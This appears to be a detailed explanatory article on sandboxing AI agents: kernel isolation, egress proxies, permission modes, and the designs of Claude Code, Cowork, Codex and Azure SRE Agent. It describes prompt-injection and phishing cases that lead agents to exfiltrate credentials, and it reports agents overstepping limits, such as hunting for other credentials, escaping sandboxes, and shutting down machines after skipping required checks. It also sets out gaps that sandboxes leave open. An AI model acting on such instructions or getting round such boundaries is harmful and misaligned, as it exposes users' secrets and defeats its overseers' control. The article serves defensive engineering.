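# Sandboxing AI agents that run code and call tools: process isolation, network proxies and placeholder credentials

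## What a sandbox for an AI agent must prevent

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. People use agents to write and test software, search through files and operate online accounts, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. The access agents need for this work also lets them delete files, leak private data or misuse an account. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, processes and network destinations a program can reach, whatever the program tries. For an agent, these limits are set in advance and enforced by something other than the model.

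### The agent loop and the machine under it

A language model on its own only produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses that text to carry out tasks. The surrounding program sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for the program to do something, such as list the files in a folder. The program runs the command, appends the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, and one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same division of labour for the Claude models, which only output requests for other software to act on. Because ordinary software carries out every action, it can also refuse to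 do so.

The commands an agent starts are ordinary processes, and they act on the machine through its kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls files, memory, processes and network connections. To open a file, a process must make a system call, which is a request that the kernel either grants or refuses. The Linux manual page *syscalls(2)* describes the system call as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel". A limit at this level applies to the command the model requested and to any script or program that command starts.

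Much of an agent's work also goes over the network. A proxy is a program that receives a request and passes it on to its destination, so whoever runs the proxy can inspect or refuse the request. An API key is a secret string that identifies an account to an online service. Anyone who holds the key can act as that account, from any computer, until the owner cancels it. Most agents need at least one key, because the model usually runs on its provider's servers and the loop has to reach it there.

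Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, take the comparison with the kernel further. In their analogy the model is an untrusted user, its tools are system calls, and the software around the model has the kernel's job of refusing what the rules forbid. An operating system does not depend on the good behaviour of its users, and they argue that an agent's protections must likewise hold after an attacker has manipulated the model. The four agents they examined fell short of this. In all four, the code that controlled file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processed untrusted input. (These were general-purpose assistants that users extend with third-party add-ons. The study left out coding agents, on the grounds that their makers control the environment more tightly.)

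### Three sources of harm

In Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company's engineers sort the risks by where the harmful action starts.

Harm can start with the user, who may direct the agent maliciously or carelessly. A careless user might ask the agent to run a destructive command without understanding what it does.

The model itself can take a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from an internal incident log. An agent met a login error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other credentials that might work. It was trying to finish the task and had no hostile intent. Better models do not clearly reduce the danger, because although they make fewer plain mistakes, they also find more ways around restrictions. Anthropic has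 seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task.

Harm can also start with an outside attacker, who may attack the software around the agent in conventional ways or use prompt injection, which places instructions in material the agent reads so that it acts for someone other than its user. A code repository's README file is a typical place for such instructions. Even if the tool that fetches the file has passed every malware check, the file's text still goes straight to the model.

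In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C doubts that developers can simply fix prompt injection. A database can keep instructions and data strictly apart, so a well-written program never executes what a stranger typed into a form, but a language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Training can make a model less likely to follow instructions that arrive as data, but there is no boundary inside the model to enforce. He advises putting more effort into deterministic safeguards, which do not rely on a model's judgement, to limit what the system can do after an injection succeeds.

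### Why approval prompts are not enough

One safeguard is to ask the user before each action. At launch, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, read files freely but asked permission before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of the prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number of prompts grew. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the approval rate at 97%.

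Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. An experiment in the same announcement provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor, which replaced one permission prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The absolute numbers call for some caution because the testers worked in an artificial environment and had less to lose than a developer with a real project, and because Anthropic was making the case for an automated replacement. But the stakes did not change during a session, so low stakes do not easily explain the decline.

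*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents mishandling files in ordinary use and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a Python setup script authorises whatever code the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure, so a run of approvals may reflect habit and fatigue more than growing trust.

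The usual alternative is to have a second model approve actions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of commercial agents, found that this is often the only option besides constant prompts, and that users may have little or no control over the automated reviewer. Anthropic's version, auto mode, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans in August 2026. A classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and blocks actions that look dangerous or exceed what the user authorised. It does not receive the agent's explanations or the output of tools, so neither the agent's arguments nor hostile text in a file can influence it directly.

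Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent had gone past its instructions while trying to help, and it let about 17% through. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. In the later experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the planted commands, far more than the tired humans did.

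Auto mode did much worse in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, which tested it on deliberately ambiguous tasks, where the user's goal was clear but its scope or the risk was not. According to figures in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 115 of 142 dangerous actions (81%) went through. Part of the gap comes from edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier, but the classifier still missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions it did review. Because the tasks were designed to be ambiguous, 81% is not an estimate for everyday work, but it does mean that the 17% figure reflects a particular mix of actions and should not be applied to very different ones.

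The best evidence for relying on the model comes from tests of prompt injection. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator working for Anthropic, made 720 injection attempts against three Claude models running auto mode, and Anthropic reported that none succeeded. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's own automatic reviewer, 5.83% of attempts succeeded. However, the attacks were fixed in advance and tuned against an older model, whereas a determined attacker would adapt after each failure. On a different benchmark, Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and around 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts.

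### The phishing exercise of February 2026

In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic ran a controlled attack on the company's own staff. An employee received an email that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Most of the prompt was routine setup work, but one step told the agent to read the cloud credentials on the employee's machine and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. Anthropic reported that Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs of the prompt.

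A check on user intent compares what the agent is doing with what the user asked for. Here there was no discrepancy to find, because the user had entered the instruction. Filters on web pages and tool results did not help either, because the text did not arrive by those routes. Anthropic's engineers say that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. Twenty-five runs of one prompt do not establish a general success rate for phishing, and the exercise provides little evidence of how many employees would fall for such an email. But even a low rate would show that an agent can hand over credentials while faithfully following its user's instructions.

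By August 2026 Anthropic had put data exfiltration in a category that the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request. Because this rule applies regardless of consent, it could in principle stop the phished prompt where an intent check could not, but it still depends on a model recognising exfiltration. Limits on the environment work without that recognition. If the agent cannot open the credentials file or has no route to the unknown address, the theft fails regardless of who asked for it.

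### What the fall in prompts measures

Such limits bound the damage any one command can do, so the agent can run commands without asking for permission. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84% in internal use.

The 84% figure measures the reduction in interruptions, not security. A sandbox misconfigured to let commands reach every server on the internet would cut prompts by at least as much, since fewer commands would hit a boundary and trigger one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that automatic approval inside a sandbox keeps exposure bounded only when the configuration is correct. Fewer prompts may well help security indirectly if people read the remaining ones more carefully. The decline in the testers' attention makes that plausible, but the 84% figure doesn't measure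 this effect.

### Why file limits and network limits need each other

A sandbox restricts an agent's access to both files and the network. The two protections depend on each other, so choosing only one is not enough.

If an operator restricts only file access and leaves the network open, the agent can send anything it reads to anyone, and it has to read something to work. The harm depends on what it can read. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user enables it, as of December 2026, and its default settings limit where commands can write but let them read almost the whole computer. According to Anthropic's documentation, this includes credential files unless the user lists them for protection.

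If the operator restricts only the network, a command inside the sandbox cannot contact an unapproved server, but it can change a file that an unrestricted program will load later, and that program has the network access the command lacked. Claude Code has a setting that turns off file restrictions while keeping network restrictions, and Anthropic warns of this risk when describing the setting. Locking the list of permitted domains reduces the risk but does not remove it, because the lock applies only to commands inside the sandbox.

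Anthropic cautions that even when an agent's file and network access are both limited, any setup that allows outgoing traffic can leak data the agent can read. It is therefore worth reducing the number of files the agent can read and destinations it can reach.

### The running example

One small task can test every layer of a sandbox. A developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in Python code kept in a private repository on a hosting service. The agent has to edit files in the repository, run the test, install one package from the public Python package index, call a model provider, and push the fix to one branch (a separate line of versions of the code). An outsider has contributed a file to the repository with instructions for any agent that reads it to send the developer's cloud credentials to an address the outsider controls.

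The task needs three network destinations and two secrets: a key for the model provider and a credential for the hosting service. The planted instruction is the easy part of the problem because the task does not need the cloud credentials, so the operator can put them out of the agent's reach without losing anything.

Other parts are harder to secure. The Python package may run its own code during installation, and checks on the model's choices won't detect what that code does. The agent must be able to reach the hosting service, which also accepts uploads to other people's accounts. Even without an attacker, if the service rejects the push, the agent may look for another credential, as the agent in Anthropic's incident log did, or try another branch. For the cloud version of Claude Code, Anthropic built a proxy that checks, among other things, that a push goes only to the configured branch.

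The table lists each failure with the layer that should stop it. An egress proxy is a program outside the sandbox that receives all outgoing traffic and forwards only what its rules permit. An allowlist is a list of permitted destinations or actions, and anything not on it is refused.

| What could go wrong | Layer that should stop it | What that layer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A command opens the cloud credentials | Limits on reading files | Secrets inside the repository itself |
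| A command changes files that programs outside the sandbox will run | Limits on writing files | Harmful changes to the project's own code |
| A command sends data to the outsider's server | Network block, with an egress proxy and an allowlist as the only way out | Uploads to permitted destinations |
| The agent uploads private code to an outsider's account on the hosting service | Proxy rules on accounts and types of request | Data inside requests that the rules permit |
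| Code in the Python package attacks the kernel | A separate kernel for the sandbox | Flaws in the software that runs that kernel |
| A command copies the model provider's key | Real key outside the sandbox, placeholder inside | Misuse of the account through the proxy during the task |
| The agent pushes to the wrong branch | Proxy check on the branch | A bad change on the right branch |

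## Deciding which parts of the agent run inside the sandbox

A sandbox restricts only the programs that run inside it, and an agent consists of several programs: the loop, the commands it starts as separate processes, and often MCP servers, which offer tools or data to agents through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. An operator can sandbox single commands, the whole agent (the loop and everything it starts), or a whole session on a remote machine.

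Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* compares these options for Claude Code. It suggests the built-in sandbox, which confines single commands and takes little effort to set up, for reducing permission prompts in everyday work. For unattended runs, it considers that sandbox insufficient and recommends confining the whole Claude Code process, using an environment such as a container or a virtual machine. A container is a group of processes that has a restricted view of the machine but shares the host's kernel, while a virtual machine simulates a complete computer with its own kernel. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a similar choice for Codex, which can restrict commands on the user's own machine or run whole tasks in the cloud, in containers that OpenAI manages.

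### Three designs for three kinds of user

Anthropic built a different boundary for each of its three main agent products. The table gives the designs as the company's engineers described them in May 2026. Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work.

| Product | Where the agent's code runs | What that code can reach | What depends on the user's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Files in that session, and none on the user's computer | Very little |
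| Claude Code with its sandbox on | The user's machine, under limits on each command | Almost all files for reading, the project folder for writing, and the network only with approval | Whether a command or an exception is safe |
| Claude Cowork, original design | A virtual machine on the user's desktop | The folders the user connects | Which folders and online accounts to connect |

The claude.ai container can't do much damage to the user, but it can't do much with the user's files either. It mainly protects Anthropic's servers and isolates customers from each other. Claude Code has to work on a real project, so Anthropic accepted wider access and relied on developers to judge the exceptions. Cowork's typical user can't be expected to do that. Anthropic's engineers give the example of a one-line shell command that finds and deletes every temporary file in a folder, which is gibberish to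 someone who doesn't use a shell. They concluded that when judging an exception takes expertise the user lacks, the boundary should always be on and allow no exceptions.

This rule is sound for people who cannot read commands, but it is a weaker reason to trust people who can, because they may not be paying attention. Claude Code's users developed approval fatigue within weeks. Anthropic also found that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted the agent more often. They had switched from checking each step to watching for trouble, which gets harder as agents write longer commands or work in groups.

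### Why Cowork's loop left the virtual machine

The first version of Cowork ran the agent loop inside the virtual machine along with everything else, which Anthropic saw as a security advantage. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides whether to restrict each command, so an injected instruction or a tired user's approval can let a command run unrestricted. The first version of Cowork had no outside program that could make such an exception.

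The drawback was that if the virtual machine failed to start, the loop failed too and Cowork became unusable. Anthropic moved the loop onto the user's computer and left code execution in the virtual machine. Now, when the virtual machine fails in a local session, only shell commands and other code stop working. Claude can still talk to the user, help find the fault and use its file and web tools.

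Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine. They were hard to audit there, and updates to the virtual machine broke the software they depended on. Some could not run inside it at all because they had to connect to other programs on the computer, such as a database. Anthropic now treats local MCP servers like any other software a user installs and lets company administrators decide which ones to permit.

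The virtual machine still limits any code the agent runs, so Anthropic's engineers consider the loss of security minimal. However, the agent's own file and web tools now run outside it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, a permission system in the application enforces the folder and network rules for those tools. A mistake in that system could expose any file the application can open, whereas in the original design the tools could access only what the user had shared with the virtual machine. This risk is worth taking seriously because, in the engineers' experience across their products, the standard isolation software held up but the parts they had written themselves had flaws.

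The virtual machine has also had problems. TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (July 2026) reported that researchers at Accomplish AI had shown a local Cowork session reading and writing Mac files outside the connected folder.

As of October 2026, most of this applies only to the local sessions that remain on existing desktop installations. New sessions run in the cloud by default, with the agent loop and the code together in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers. Felix Rieseberg of Anthropic gave practical reasons for the move in a statement reproduced in *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (Willison, 2026). He said users disliked the virtual machine's effect on disk space, battery life and speed, and disliked that work stopped when they closed their laptops.

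A cloud session can still reach the user's computer through the desktop app. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* lists local files, local MCP servers, the browser and the screen as available to the session. The app limits file access to connected folders and checks each local tool call against the user's permissions. If the user closes the app, the session loses access to the computer but the work continues. A user who leaves the app open with many folders connected therefore gives up much of the separation that the remote sandbox provides.

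### What a command sandbox leaves uncovered

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers the shell commands Claude runs and any processes those commands start. Anthropic's documentation lists many things the sandbox does not cover. In the table below, a hook is a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a set point, such as the start of a session.

| Outside the command sandbox | What limits it instead |
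|---|---|
| Built-in tools for reading files, editing files and fetching web pages | Claude Code's permission rules |
| Screen control, which uses the real desktop | A permission prompt for each application |
| Local MCP servers and hooks, once running | Nothing beyond the user's own access rights |
| Commands on the user's exclusion list | Permission rules, prompts or the automatic classifier |
| Commands the agent retries outside after a failure | The user, the classifier or an existing rule, depending on the mode |

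A sandbox setting that stops commands from reading a file does not stop the built-in Read tool, and the sandbox's list of permitted domains does not limit the built-in web fetcher. In the running example, a developer who blocked the cloud credentials only for sandboxed commands would need a separate permission rule to stop the Read tool from reading them.

Some programs, such as the container tool Docker, can't work inside the sandbox and have to be excluded from it. An excluded command has no file or network restrictions, so Anthropic advises keeping each exclusion narrow. If a program needs only one more folder or server, it is safer to allow access to it in the sandbox's settings and keep the program inside. Anthropic also warns against excluding anything that runs a script from the project folder, since the agent can edit the script.

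Retries outside the sandbox need more care, because the agent can start them. When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside. In manual mode the user sees a prompt that marks the command as unsandboxed, in auto mode the classifier decides, and in the mode that bypasses permissions the command runs without approval. If the user has already written a rule approving a command, that rule also approves its retry outside the sandbox, with no prompt. The user may have written the rule only to avoid repeated prompts, without meaning to let the command run outside the sandbox.

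Two settings close most of this gap. With `allowUnsandboxedCommands` set to false, Claude Code ignores requests to retry a command outside the sandbox. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default, but exits if `failIfUnavailable` is set to true. This second setting makes the sandbox fail closed, which means refusing to run when a protection is missing or broken. Neither setting removes the exclusion list or affects the file tools, hooks or MCP servers.

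### Project settings and the trust prompt

A repository can include settings for the agent, so its author can influence how the agent runs. Claude Code prompts users to confirm that they trust a folder before it works there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, however, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the user had agreed. In the most direct case, Claude Code read the project's settings during startup, before it showed the trust prompt. Those settings could define a hook, so a developer who opened a stranger's repository just to review it could run the stranger's command.

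Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts the trust prompt before it reads or runs anything from the project's configuration. The engineers advise other developers to treat opening a project or loading its settings as they would treat a request from the internet.

The fix gives the decision back to the user but does not make it easier. Someone who trusts a folder to get on with the work also accepts its hooks, which the command sandbox does not confine. Repository settings could also loosen the sandbox. From version 2.1.285, Claude Code ignores these changes, including exclusions, when an administrator's settings or the user's launch options have turned off the unsandboxed retry.

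Running the whole Claude Code process inside the sandbox puts hooks, file tools and local MCP servers behind one boundary, but it also puts the loop's credential for the model provider in the same sandbox as untrusted code. OpenAI warns that when Codex runs in a development container with Codex's own sandbox switched off, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials. The loop also needs to write to its configuration folder, so a confined session could leave behind a hook or permission rule that takes effect in a later, unconfined session. To prevent this, Anthropic tells users of its sandbox runtime, which applies the command sandbox's limits to a whole process, to block writes to the settings files in that folder.

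### Local and remote tools

Approving a tool means different things depending on where the tool runs. A local tool runs on the user's machine, where the user can read its code and pin its version so that it doesn't change unnoticed. A remote tool runs on someone else's server, and Anthropic points out that its owner can change what it does at any time after approval. Anthropic continually reviews the tools in its own directory. It advises treating any others as untrusted and trying them first on fake data in an environment where they can do little harm.

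Microsoft's engineers ran into this problem when they found that an MCP server could expand what it offered without notice after they had approved it, and that the protocol had no way to detect the change. Microsoft says it has closed this gap but does not explain how.

Local tools are easier to check than remote ones, but mistakes with them are more dangerous because a local MCP server in Claude Code runs with the user's full access by default. A remote tool has no such access to the machine and receives only what the agent sends it and whatever account access the user has granted. So it makes sense to confine a local tool like any other program, and to limit the data sent to a remote tool and its account permissions.

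Text returned by either kind of tool can contain a prompt injection, even when the tool is not malicious. Anthropic therefore recommends inspecting results before they reach the model. Once they have reached it, the logs may show only a successful, authorised request. For outgoing calls, Codex always asks for approval when a tool's description marks an action as destructive. This helps prevent accidents with correctly labelled tools, but as OpenAI describes the rule, it depends on the tool's own description.

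### How Microsoft moved its controls out of the agent's reach

Azure SRE Agent is a Microsoft product that investigates and repairs faults in running cloud systems. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (August 2026), the Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal explain why they rebuilt it. Their first design kept the agent loop, the model's code, the tools and the credentials on one machine, a layout inherited from coding assistants. They decided to change it because of four incidents, none of which involved an attacker.

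In an early test, the agent's short-lived credential for GitHub, a code-hosting service, expired. The agent read the source code of its own loop, worked out the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new credentials to disk. Another time, it had no tool for reading a screenshot, so it uploaded the test image to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. It also found a customer's credential in a repository, quoted it in its findings and stored it in memory with a note never to use it. In the fourth incident, the agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. The logging service failed after the third check. The agent remembered a similar case in which a shutdown had been safe and went ahead with the shutdown.

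Microsoft split the system so that the agent loop stays in a trusted runtime and the model's code and tools run in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel and few simulated devices. Each agent has its own microVM, connected to the runtime by a narrow interface. Inside the microVM, the agent can install packages and start processes freely, but it cannot read or change the software that sets its policy, supplies its tools or handles its credentials. The engineers argue that better checks inside the old design would not have worked, because an agent that can inspect a check can also change, stop or bypass it.

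The split directly addresses the first two incidents. The agent can no longer read the loop's source code, and the network boundary blocks the upload. The split helps less with the credential in the repository, because the agent has to read repositories to do its job. Microsoft is testing a filter for this that removes secrets from tool output before it reaches the model. The wrongful shutdown is a different problem, because the agent did the wrong thing through a permitted route. As of August 2026, Microsoft lets the agent read freely, requires human approval for every change and blocks deletions. It is building a separate guard to let low-risk changes through, based on the operation, its target and the evidence for it. Microsoft calls this the least settled part of the design.

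Several people share each agent, so Microsoft also sets the agent's tools, visible memory and credentials according to who is asking, before the model starts reasoning. Otherwise a user with few rights could act with the agent's rights. The engineers still found gaps after the rebuild. In one case, they had blocked an action in one tool, but the agent could still carry it out by a different route. They publish no failure rates from before and after the rebuild, so their account explains the design well but does not measure how much safer it made the product.

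Local Cowork sessions also keep the loop outside a virtual machine. But while Microsoft put the tools inside the sandbox with the code, local Cowork runs the file tools and local MCP servers alongside the loop on the user's computer, where a mistake can reach personal files.

### Where the parts of the running example go

The developer in the running example uses a ready-made coding agent whose loop and file tools share one process. Adopting Microsoft's split would mean rebuilding the agent, so the practical choice is to put the whole agent inside a container or virtual machine.

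The test and the package installation belong inside the sandbox because both run code the developer did not write. The file tools belong there too, because the planted instruction can direct them as easily as a command. The agent's loop also runs inside. The outsider's file enters with the repository, and the model may well read it, but the cloud credentials stay outside because the developer never shares the folder that holds them.

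The controls also stay outside the sandbox: the egress proxy, the real keys for the model provider and the hosting service, and the check on which branch receives the push. Keeping them outside matters more when the agent's loop runs inside, where code from the Python package might tamper with it. The developer supplies the agent's settings from outside and makes them read-only. The task needs no MCP servers, hooks or screen control, so the developer leaves them off.

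The repository could be kept inside or outside the sandbox. If the agent works directly in the developer's own folder, it can change files that later run outside the sandbox, such as build scripts and Git hooks, which are scripts that the version-control program Git runs automatically. Docker, whose sandboxes run a whole agent in a microVM, warns that changes to Git hooks do not appear in Git's usual list of changes, so the developer has to check them separately. Docker also offers a clone mode, in which the agent cannot write to the original repository. Clone mode suits this task because the finished fix leaves the sandbox through a Git push, so the agent never needs to write to the developer's copy.

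## Restricting commands with the operating system's own controls

Containers use Linux kernel features to limit what a program can do. Claude Code and Codex use many of the same features to limit individual commands on the user's own machine. The developer in the running example may prefer this to a container because it takes less setup, or may use it as a second layer inside a container.

### One command from request to refusal

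Suppose Claude Code is running on a Linux laptop with its sandbox on, and the developer has blocked reads of the home directory. The model follows the planted instruction and outputs a request to run `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, which would print the developer's cloud credentials.

Claude Code receives the request and checks it against its permission rules. In the sandbox's auto-allow mode, it approves most sandboxed commands without a prompt. It then starts the program bubblewrap, which sets up a restricted environment and starts a shell inside it. The shell starts `cat`, which makes a system call to open the file. The kernel applies the restrictions on that process and returns an error code instead of opening the file. `cat` prints an error message and exits, and Claude Code adds the message to the conversation.

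The kernel blocks access to the file however the command is worded. A Python script or a malicious package's installer that tried to open it would also get an error. Anthropic contrasts this with permission rules, which are checked against the text of a command before it runs. The sandbox limits the running process, so it holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

### How Linux confines a process

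A namespace gives a group of processes its own view of one part of the system. In a new mount namespace, processes can have a different set of folders from the rest of the machine, or the same folders with different write access. A process namespace hides programs running outside it. A network namespace has its own network connections, or none. Claude Code runs sandboxed commands in a network namespace with no connection to the user's network, so their traffic has to go through a proxy. A user namespace lets a user without administrator rights create the other kinds.

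Bubblewrap creates these namespaces and arranges the files inside them. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*, gives an approximate version of the bubblewrap command behind Codex's default mode. The command mounts the whole disk as read-only, then the project folder on top as writable, then the project's `.git` folder on top of that as read-only again. Another option kills the sandboxed processes if Codex exits unexpectedly.

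This layering can leave stray files behind in Claude Code. To block writes to a settings file that does not exist yet, the sandbox creates an empty read-only placeholder at that path while a command runs. If something kills the session before it can clean up, the placeholder remains, and later attempts to save a setting there fail. The `claude doctor` command lists any leftover placeholders so the user can delete them.

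Seccomp restricts which system calls a process can make. A filter can check the call and the numbers passed with it, but it cannot read a file path, so it cannot allow one file and refuse another. It is better suited to blocking whole kinds of operation. An older guide to Codex on Mintlify, a site that hosts software documentation, describes a seccomp filter that blocks network operations when network access is off and stops processes from gaining extra privileges. Codex uses seccomp alongside bubblewrap by default. Claude Code's seccomp filter is optional and blocks a type of local connection discussed below.

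Landlock restricts access to files by path, without changing the process's view of the disk. A program lists the folders it still needs and the kinds of access it needs to them, and the kernel refuses the rest. Landlock requires Linux 5.13 or later. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) described a Linux sandbox that combined Landlock for files with seccomp for the network. Codex moved to bubblewrap in version 0.115 and kept Landlock as a fallback for systems where bubblewrap cannot work.

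Bubblewrap handles exceptions better than Landlock. A Landlock rule grants access to a folder and everything beneath it, which makes it awkward to allow writes to a project but not to the `.git` folder inside. With bubblewrap, Codex can add the exception as another mount. Codex uses bubblewrap for policies with such exceptions and refuses those that the available method cannot enforce.

None of these mechanisms stops a command from using up the machine's memory or starting thousands of processes. Linux has a separate feature, control groups, that limits the memory, processor time and number of processes available to a group of programs. Anthropic and OpenAI describe their local Linux sandboxes as limits on files and the network, so an unattended agent also needs resource limits set separately, for example on the container that holds it.

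### Why starting another program does not help

Running a test can start dozens of other programs. On Linux, each new process inherits its parent's namespaces, seccomp filter and Landlock rules. The new process can add restrictions but can't remove the inherited ones. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists Git, package managers and test runners among the tools that inherit the sandbox's restrictions when Codex starts them.

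A sandboxed command passes its restrictions only to the processes it starts. If the command sends a request to a program already running outside the sandbox, that program carries out the request with its own permissions. Several of the weaknesses described below come from this.

### Seatbelt on macOS

Seatbelt, Apple's built-in framework, has the kernel check a process's operations against a list of rules called a profile. The process uses the real disk, not a rearranged copy. Codex generates a profile for the user's chosen mode and starts the command under it with Apple's `sandbox-exec` tool.

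Codex's Seatbelt profile blocks whatever it does not explicitly allow. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Inside the Codex Sandbox* that Codex turns off network access by leaving out the network permissions. When the user has set up a proxy, the profile allows connections to the proxy's ports on the same machine and blocks external connections. Claude Code uses Seatbelt similarly.

### The Windows sandbox for Codex

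Windows had no ready-made equivalent. As of October 2026, Claude Code runs commands on native Windows without a sandbox. Anthropic tells users who want one to run Claude Code inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux on Windows.

OpenAI built its own Windows sandbox for Codex. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen describes three existing Windows features that the company rejected. AppContainer suits applications whose exact needs are known in advance, whereas a coding agent may run almost any developer tool. Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine, so it cannot work directly on the user's project, and it is missing from Windows Home. The third option was to label the project folder as low-trust and run Codex at the same level, but that would have let every other low-trust process on the machine write to the project as well.

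The first prototype relied on Windows file permissions. OpenAI created an artificial identity for the sandbox and gave it write access to the project folder, except for `.git` and the agent's own settings. Commands ran with a write-restricted token, which makes Windows allow a write only if both the user and at least one identity on a short list attached to the token have permission to write to the file.

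This worked for files but not for the network. Blocking traffic properly required the Windows firewall, which required administrator rights that OpenAI wanted to avoid requesting. The prototype instead changed environment variables so that common tools would send their traffic to a dead address. Any program that ignored the variables could still connect, so Wiesen judged the method too weak to keep.

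The current design requires administrator approval during setup. It creates two extra Windows users. A firewall rule blocks all outgoing traffic from one of them, and offline commands run as that user. The write-restricted token still applies. The new users cannot read most of the real user's files by default, so the setup program has to grant them access to common folders.

Two weaknesses remain. The token's short list includes Everyone, the Windows identity that covers all users, so a folder that Everyone can write to may pass both checks. Codex warns about such folders, and OpenAI's *Windows* advises users to correct the folders' permissions. Some companies block the administrator setup, and Codex can then fall back to the older design, which has weaker network protection. Users of company laptops should check which version they have.

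Microsoft is building similar controls into Windows. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers, or MXC, which lets developers state what an agent may access, and Windows enforces those limits. OpenAI is one of the partners. Code changes collected in Navigara's *iceweasel-oai* (2026) show that Codex added MXC in September 2026 as an option that is off by default. According to the same changes, MXC cannot block direct connections between a sandboxed command and other programs on the same machine.

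### Default access in Claude Code and Codex

The table compares the defaults for local commands. The Claude Code column is based on Anthropic's documentation as of October 2026, and the Codex column describes Codex's standard mode for editing a project.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until the user turns it on | On |
| Reading | Almost the whole computer | Almost the whole computer |
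| Writing | The project, folders the user adds and one temporary folder | The project and temporary folders |
| Network | No domains allowed at first; new ones need approval | Off |
| Read-only inside the project | Most agent settings, editor settings, shell start-up files, and Git's hooks and configuration | All of `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` |

The biggest difference is in the first row. Once both sandboxes are on, their file limits are similar, and neither stops a command from reading the cloud credentials in the running example.

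Both products make certain files inside the project read-only because programs outside the sandbox load or run them. For example, Claude Code itself loads the permission rules and runs the hooks in its settings. Codex lets users explicitly override its protection of `.codex`, but Claude Code users can't exempt a protected path without turning off file restrictions altogether.

Codex's defaults block writes to the `.git` folder, so a commit, which has to write there, needs an exception to the sandbox. Claude Code protects only the parts of `.git` that can cause other code to run, so commits work normally, but a faulty command can damage the local history. Such damage matters less in the running example, where the hosting service has another copy.

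Users can loosen these defaults, so an organisation may want to limit which settings they can choose. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* gives the company's own configuration, which allows only the read-only and project-editing modes, so users cannot run Codex without a sandbox.

### Settings for the running example

The developer wants commands to write only in the project and to read nothing else in the home directory. The first part is nearly the default. For the second, Anthropic's *Sandboxing* published this configuration:

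```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": ["."]
    }
  }
}
```

The first rule blocks the home directory, including the cloud credentials, and the second restores access to the project. The dot refers to the project only when the configuration is in the project's settings file. In the user's general settings file, it would refer to Claude Code's configuration folder, and the project would stay blocked. Anthropic now also offers a setting, `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`, which has a similar effect without path rules.

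Anthropic has changed how overlapping rules work. In May 2026, permission to read took precedence over a block, but by October the rule with the narrower path applied. A developer can now restore read access to a project while still blocking a file of secrets inside it. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, updated at the end of August, still gives the earlier rule.

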